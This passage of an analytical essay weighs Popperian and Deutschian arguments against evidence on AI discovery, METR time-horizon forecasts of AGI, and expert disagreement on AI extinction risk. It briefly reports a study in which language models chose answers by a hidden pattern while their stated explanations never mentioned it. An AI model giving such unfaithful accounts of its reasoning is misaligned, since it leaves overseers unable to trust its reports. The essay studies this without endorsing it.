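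Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepted the division for the sake of argument but still rejected the conclusion. He compared two cases with the same logical relations between evidence and hypothesis. In the first, the evidence raises the probability of h from 0.5 to 0.6, and in the second, it lowers that probability from 0.7 to 0.6. In both, the probability of "if e, then h" falls by 0.2, so the difference between the cases must lie in "h or e", which gains 0.3 in the first and only 0.1 in the second. That difference comes from how probable "h or e" was to begin with, and deduction can't account for it because the deductive relations are the same in both cases.

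These replies seem to refute the claim that probability leaves no room for induction. But even if the Popper–Miller argument were sound, it would not show that AI can't create knowledge, because it concerns whether evidence supports a hypothesis, not where the hypothesis came from. Popper thought a theory could come from anywhere, including a hunch, as Velthoven and Marcus explain. If so, he had no reason to reject a theory because a language model produced it, and would instead have asked whether it survived criticism.

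### When learning from examples works

Computer scientists have asked a narrower question, which is how well a rule will work on new cases when a program picks the rule that best fits its examples. Statistical learning theory answers this question under certain conditions.

In the simplest version, a program chooses from a fixed list of N rules after seeing m examples. Its chosen rule will usually do somewhat worse on new cases than it did on the examples. Except with some small probability δ, its error rate will rise by no more than

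√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and a δ of 1 percent, this comes to about 2.4 percentage points. With 100 examples, it is 24 points. Making the list a thousand times longer matters much less, since a million rules and 10,000 examples give about 3 points.

The formula holds only if the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. This is roughly Hume's missing premise that the future will resemble the past, and it can't be proved mathematically. The program that mistook green backgrounds for dogs could do very well on more pictures from the same collection and still fail on dogs indoors.

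Most learning systems choose from an infinite number of rules, so counting the rules doesn't work. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a substitute, now known as the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a set of rules can fit. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, explain it with points on a page, each marked plus or minus, and a straight line that has to separate the pluses from the minuses. You can place three points so that some line will separate them however you mark them, but you can't do this with four. For example, no line works if the four points are the corners of a square and only opposite corners have the same mark. The VC dimension of straight lines on a page is therefore three. Mathematicians can give a guarantee like the one above if the dimension is finite, but not if it is infinite.

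This resembles Popper's view that a theory able to fit any data is unscientific because it takes no risk of being wrong. He defined the "dimension" of a theory as, roughly, the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whatever they turn out to be. But Corfield and colleagues show that this measure differs from the VC dimension. If three points in a row are marked plus, minus, plus, no straight line can separate the pluses from the minus, so the Popper dimension of straight lines is two. For flat boundaries in spaces with more dimensions, the VC dimension keeps rising while Popper's stays at two.

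Popper also made mistakes with his own measure. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, although strictly speaking three observed positions in a straight line would refute it. And he thought that theories with fewer adjustable numbers were easier to refute. But a rule based on a sine wave has only one adjustable number, its frequency, and for any number of points, there is a set of that size that such a rule can fit however the points are labelled.

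Corfield and colleagues read Popper more charitably, as someone interested in a different kind of learning. In most machine learning, the program takes the data it is given and tries to predict more of the same. A Popperian scientist looks for cases that would refute a claim. For example, if someone claims that a flat surface can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size, the scientist takes a woman and a man and then looks for a larger woman whose measurements lie on a straight line with theirs. One such woman refutes the claim, even if she is so unusual that the rule would still work for nearly everyone. Seldin and Schölkopf similarly distinguish active falsification from passive learning in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*.

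Learning theory offers a guarantee that Popper lacked, about how accurate a rule will probably be. Corfield and colleagues note that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* doesn't explain how far to trust a well-tested theory's predictions, although everyone trusts astronomers about the next eclipse. A learning guarantee doesn't require anyone to call the rule itself probably true, and they suggest that Popper might have accepted something like it.

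John Norton, a philosopher of science, is less conciliatory. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, he argues that science is thoroughly inductive. When skeptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published careful defenses, and both relied heavily on induction. Norton thinks Hume's problem arises only if induction must follow universal rules. In his view, facts about the subject determine which inductions are safe. A few samples are enough to establish the melting point of a chemical element, because samples of an element are generally alike, but a few samples of wax are much weaker evidence of how other wax melts. A Humean would ask how we learned that samples of an element are alike, and the answer would involve more induction.

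So a program can learn reliable rules from data, given the right facts about where the data come from, and learning from examples is not simply an error. But this doesn't explain how today's chatbots work. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks could memorize pictures with randomly assigned labels, so they were flexible enough to fit almost anything. The classical guarantees are almost empty for networks this flexible, yet the networks did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. The guarantees also apply only to predictions, not to explanations.

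### Guessing and checking by machine

Some AI systems look much more Popperian than a picture sorter. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system it had tried on a problem related to the card game Set. Each card in Set has four features, and players look for certain combinations of three cards. The most cards you can lay out without any such combination is 20. Mathematicians study the same question with more features. For eight features, the best known answer was 496 cards until FunSearch found a way to lay out 512.

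It did this by trial and error. The researchers wrote a program to score any proposed layout. A language model then wrote many short programs for constructing layouts. A computer ran them, threw out those that broke the rules and gave the most successful ones back to the model to build on. Other systems do something similar with proofs. A language model proposes the steps, and a proof-checking program such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before.

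This is recognizably conjecture and refutation. It also gets around Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating can't generate guesses, since the language model supplies them. The 512-card layout couldn't have been in the training data, because nobody knew of one. Deutsch could reply that the knowledge may have come from the programmers, which is why he doubted in *The Beginning of Infinity* that computer simulations of evolution had created any. DeepMind's researchers did choose the problem, write the scoring program and supply the outline of a solution. But they didn't know the answer, so it seems a stretch to credit them with all of the knowledge.

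The likeness ends with the criterion, which these systems can't criticize. FunSearch couldn't decide that card layouts weren't worth studying, or that its score measured the wrong thing. A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Somebody has to criticize the criterion, and it often needs correcting. When Epoch AI, a research institute, revised its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, it corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems. A system that learned only to match the old answer key would have learned some of its errors.

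Still, it's possible to create knowledge without choosing the problem. A doctoral student whose supervisor gives her a problem and tells her what would count as a solution creates knowledge if she solves it. Deutsch's requirement that a thinker set its own objectives is reasonable for a universal explainer, but not for a single discovery.

Many subjects have no equivalent of a proof checker. A computer can reject an invalid proof in seconds, but a theory about a disease may take years of experiments to refute, and the experiments may be badly designed. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what it can do in biology or politics than it first appears.

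### The results of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that contains research-level problems. In July 2025, the best AI score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, because otherwise nobody could have marked them. The scores therefore show great mathematical skill, but they don't show that AI has added to what mathematicians know.

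The open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test, though they can also mislead. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, which was useful but produced no new mathematics.

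In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on its own. As far as he knew, the result was not in the literature, although others had proved similar results by similar methods. Erdős's wording was also unclear, so people had to work out what he meant. The proof therefore seems to be new knowledge in the ordinary sense, but not a radically new idea.

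OpenAI made a far larger claim on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that they include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, whose logic a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even for the checked proofs, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statements are the intended ones, that the results are new, and that they are important, which takes the longest. If even a small part of the collection holds up, it will be hard to maintain that AI never discovers anything.

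Credit is harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times*, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, some of the important ideas may have been in the prompt. Claude may still have contributed something, but identifying its contribution would require comparing its answers with the researchers' findings.

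In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge attempts at their own questions harshly. But the result fits the difference between proofs and other research, because the agents could make the code run but had no program that could check whether the finished study was any good.

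### What would refute the premise

Velthoven and Marcus write that even if an AI produces a literal explanation, a human user has to recognize it as one before it can serve as an explanation. But a journal editor doesn't become the author of a submission by recognizing that it is brilliant. If recognizing an explanation were enough to earn the credit for it, no machine's output could count against their position. Popperians should say in advance what would prove them wrong, and this argument makes that difficult.

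AI can find things people didn't already know. In 2023, before Velthoven and Marcus claimed otherwise, FunSearch found a new layout of 512 cards, which anyone with a computer can check. Velthoven and Marcus could reply that their claim was about explanations, and that a layout of cards explains nothing.

To refute that narrower claim, an AI would have to explain something that specialists couldn't. The explanation should make a correct prediction that rival explanations don't make, and its central idea should not come from the training data, the prompt or the people involved. The enzyme system might have been such a case if the Copenhagen group had not already been working on it. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts might qualify on a looser standard, since a good proof sometimes explains why a theorem is true, but checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it does. I don't think any result so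 far clearly meets the whole standard, which many working scientists would also struggle to meet. Still, the claim looks much less safe than it did in 2024.

Deutsch has accepted one hypothetical discovery as convincing evidence that a machine is a universal explainer, though no single discovery would show this. In a conversation in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it chose that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would settle the question, but objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else.

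David Deutsch seems to think the story behind a discovery matters as much as the physics. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not about mechanically turning them into actions. A system that solved quantum gravity because someone gave it the problem would presumably not meet his standard for general intelligence.

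It's not obvious how anyone would check the story. Language models are trained on many accounts of how scientists made their discoveries, and could produce a convincing one even if it was false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. People also invent reasons for what they do, but we have other grounds for thinking that people choose their own problems. To trust the machine's story, Deutsch would need a way to examine how it actually reached its answer. He asked for much the same thing when he criticized the Turing test in 2011.

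Altman described a GPT-8 whose output still looked like a language model's, and Deutsch accepted the test anyway. So Deutsch apparently doesn't think that producing text like a language model rules out being an AGI, which matters for the argument against scaling. He expects that no such system will pass, but that prediction could turn out to be wrong. The test also gives a government very little warning, because only an AGI that already exists can pass it.

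## Can the arrival of AGI be forecast well enough to make policy on?

To get more warning than Altman's test would give, a government needs a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that some forecasts are impossible. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its future course.

### Popper's argument

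*The Poverty of Historicism* itself, Popper thought, had only shown that historicism was a poor method. In the preface, as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes it, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
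3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

An article on Mises Wire points out that the argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper's reason for that step is that if you could say today what you will discover tomorrow, you would already have discovered it. He also claimed to have proved that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results, and he applied this to whole societies of predictors. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents it.

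Nobody can state the content of a future discovery, including any new idea that AGI may depend on, but people can predict other things about it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach about 65,000 in 1975. He was roughly right, even though engineers had yet to invent some of the methods that made it possible. Forecasters can also set bounds, since companies can't train a model next year on chips that won't have been made by then. And a mathematician who has no idea how to prove the Riemann hypothesis can still say that a proof is more likely to come this century than this week.

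Popper wrote that social scientists can still predict what will happen under given conditions, and that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. The argument therefore applies fully to AGI only if AGI requires a philosophical breakthrough, as Deutsch thinks, and not just more money, chips and ordinary engineering.

### Prediction and prophecy

*The Beginning of Infinity*, by David Deutsch, builds on Popper's argument. Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, as an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse does, and prophecy if the outcome depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. One of his examples of prophecy is Martin Rees's estimate that civilization has a 50 percent chance of surviving the 21st century. Deutsch contrasts this with Russian roulette, where the odds are known and the player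 can't change them by thinking, whereas the future of civilization depends on what people think of next. Physicists in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power at all, so they had not even judged it unlikely.

This is a good objection to treating Rees's number like the odds in a game of chance, but a less convincing one to every probability about new knowledge. The mathematician's comparison between this century and this week is a claim about probability, and it would be odd to call it prophecy. Deutsch could accept the comparison and still reject any exact figure, but legislators sometimes need only a comparison.

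The distinction also counts against confidence that AGI is far away. By Popper's argument, we can't know whether Deutsch's missing idea will turn up next year, so a Popperian government can't treat the absence of a breakthrough so far as a reason to expect none soon.

### The length of task a model can complete

Most forecasters extrapolate, and the trend they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes.

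METR gives software tasks to engineers and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

log [p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The same formula gives the time for any other success rate, which may be very different. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 at its release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

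In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. It also gives three doubling times, depending on when the trend begins.

Suppose you want to know when a model will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That is 167 times as long as an hour, which takes about 7.4 doublings, since 2^7.4 is roughly 167. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the dates are:

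| Trend fitted to models since | Days per doubling | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | early 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 | October 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 | December 2026 |

Models that can do a month's work would arrive before Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028 if either of the two faster trends holds, and about a year after the audits begin if the slowest trend holds.

The data don't determine which period to use for estimating the trend. Someone who prefers the trend since 2024 has to believe that something changed around then and that the change will last. The usual explanation is that companies began to train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, accepts this explanation but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing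 power and can no longer expand so fast. People who agree about the past can therefore still disagree about the future slope, which limits the usefulness of Fox's advice in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope more than the latest point.

Popper would have expected this difficulty. He distinguished laws from trends, and warned that a trend which has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. The clock speeds of computer chips, for example, rose exponentially for decades, then almost stopped rising around 2005. Watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help you predict that it will become a butterfly, according to a passage quoted on the blog Farnam Street. As with an audit score, you need to know why a trend has held to know when it will stop. The foundations-first writers seem right about this, though a good engineer would reach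 the same conclusion without having read Popper.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Individual models' time horizons are also uncertain, though this affects the forecast dates less than the choice of window does. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, so it shifts the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by three months on the fastest trend and six and a half on the slowest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical setting that had raised the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, which is equivalent to about a month on the fastest trend.

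A more serious problem is that METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore became least reliable as the models reached the task lengths that matter most to anyone worried about AGI.

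METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the same title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

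If a work week is 40 hours, reaching it took 5.3 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI began to release Astra about 18 months after that model, in September 2026, so each doubling took around 104 days. On the 196-day trend, models would not have reached a work week until January 2028. So far the faster windows have predicted progress much better, and the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 has not appeared. With two more doublings at 3.6 months each, models would reach a working month around April 2027. But the task suite has changed, and Faisal notes that most of the new suite's human times are estimates.

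It's also unclear what a doubling of the time horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises much as METR assumed. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which one more unit always means the same amount. He thinks that without one, claims that progress is speeding up or hitting a wall depend on what somebody happened to measure.

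Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to the data and finds that all four fit equally well but give different forecasts. The 95 percent range for when the horizon reaches 125 years is mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth is exponential, and mid-2028 to early 2032 under one curve that bends upward.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

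METR's original tasks came with a program to score the answers, which most jobs lack. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

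AI companies have begun to publish results on how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with a week on METR's suite. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its staff's real work. None met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

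Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this discredits the forecasts based on METR's chart. He finds that tasks models complete 80 percent of the time take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons others have extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam allows for this but argues that the gap is far too large for it to explain everything.

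Naam is persuasive about the level of the time horizon for real work, but less so about its trend. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. If the mix of tasks stayed about the same, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's slow trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent success between June and October, so the growth rate depends on how reliable you need the model to be.

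METR's chart may be a better guide to some of the dangers the Illinois Act covers, such as cyberattacks, than to the arrival of AGI. A cyberattack is more like METR's tasks than like a researcher's job, because the attacker can check whether it worked.

### The record of the forecasters

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Early in 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, a METR researcher made forecasts for the year. The older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. About a month later the researcher wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and by autumn the best models had reached a horizon of a work week.

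The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert puts AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts give that an 80 percent chance, so their probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But it has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That should make a government doubt the late dates somewhat, though experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right about when AI will outperform professionals at their jobs.

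*AI 2027* erred the other way, at least at first. In this scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* had noticed the shortfall by August 2025. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on a coding benchmark by the end of that month, but the best score was about 75 percent. GPT-5 could also complete tasks only up to about 25 minutes long with 80 percent success, which one commenter took as strong evidence against the scenario's curve, since it predicted four-hour tasks by the end of 2025.

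That commenter was right about 2025. But METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the forecast in *AI 2027* came true only a few months late. Naam calculates that the forecast is too high by a factor of more than 100 for real tasks inside AI companies.

METR surprised many people with a report published on November 5, 2026, after it had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz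 says this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to take METR's word for much of the report.

Some AGI forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus have drifted later. The median date for the "first general AI system" was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. Forecasts can drift like this without being wrong. If you gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, your median would stay about six and a half years away, moving a year later for every year that AGI didn't arrive.

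The Metaculus date is also hard to compare with the institute's 2047 or 2050, because Metaculus requires a system that can assemble a model car, whereas the institute leaves out physical work. A legislator who wrote "AGI by 2032" into a bill would have to say which test she meant.

### Are risk probabilities fit for policy?

People often justify regulating AGI by citing the probability that AI will cause human extinction, since an arrival date alone is not a reason to regulate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that governments should not use these probabilities. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction risk.

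A forecaster can point to similar events in the past. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20 percent if it picked a different group. There is no comparable group, or "reference class", for extinction by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligence.

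A forecaster can instead use a tested theory, but nobody has one for AI like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit the Earth.

Without either, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgment, and these judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them were close to zero. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

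Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so we can't use one to decide whom to believe, as we normally might. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on other questions won't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports that probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

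That number is so large because, in the calculation, the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about such an event, about 1,000 would be enough. So it's possible to find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, though hardly anyone has been tested this way. The objection about reference classes still applies, because skill at forecasting ordinary unlikely events may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

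Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn that much depends on how a milestone is defined. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were very little use to policymakers.

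### Acting without a number

Bayesians reply that a government can't avoid the question by declining to name a probability. Suppose an audit law would cost $2 billion and prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which would cost $1 trillion. If p is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, the law saves p × 0.1 × $1 trillion on average, which is more than it costs only if p is above 2 percent. A government that rejects the law because nobody knows p makes the same choice as one that believes p is below 2 percent. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let everyone see later whose forecasts were accurate.

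Unlike Deutsch, Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that a unique event can have a probability, and they say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends assigning one. Their objection is about the authority of the state. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's estimate of 3 percent isn't such a reason if the forecaster can't explain the number. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction.

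This is a reasonable answer to the charge of misunderstanding. A jury that acquits behaves as if the probability of guilt were below some threshold, but its reason is that the prosecution failed to prove its case. However, deciding who bears the burden of proof still involves weighing one kind of error against another. Courts put the burden on the prosecution partly because people think convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty, and someone has to make a similar comparison for AI.

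The dispute matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. A correspondent of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests starting with the decision and asking what probability would change it. If a government takes seriously estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent, like those of the AI experts, the $2 billion law's threshold of 2 percent falls inside that range, so whether to pass the law depends on which estimate the government believes. If the same law cost $100 million, the threshold would be 0.1 percent, and the law would be worth passing at every estimate in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

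But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, asked in the comments how they could know this, if the same uncertainty applies to their own claim. To say that a policy would raise the risk, you need some idea of the risk with and without it. Without a reference class, a tested theory or a track record, that is as hard for them to estimate as it is for the people they criticize.

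## Can evidence settle the dispute about AI risk before governments must decide?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds about AI, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for anyone.

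In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to discuss only AI and asked them what evidence would change their minds. It published the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse, lasting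 at least a million years, to under a million people or under $1 trillion of yearly output.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both tried to summarize the other's position. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. The researchers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

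The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate doesn't seem to have caused much of the drop among concerned participants. Six of them lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability to an AI "takeover" that didn't count as an existential catastrophe.

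Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own position. Most people in this debate couldn't do that, although listing arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding and some participants still felt misunderstood.

Adversarial collaborations don't always end this way. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars attributed the change to studies they had run with their opponents, but nobody can run such a study on the year 2100.

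Rosenberg and colleagues chose only twenty-two people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the forecasts don't show how common either view is. To find concerned participants, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project and has long supported work on AI risk. A different funder might have found people who worry about AI for different reasons. The project also began when GPT-4 was a few weeks old, so participants were guessing about systems that we can now examine.

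### How much one answer can change

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. She gives some event a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The weighted average of these should be what she believes now:

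0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

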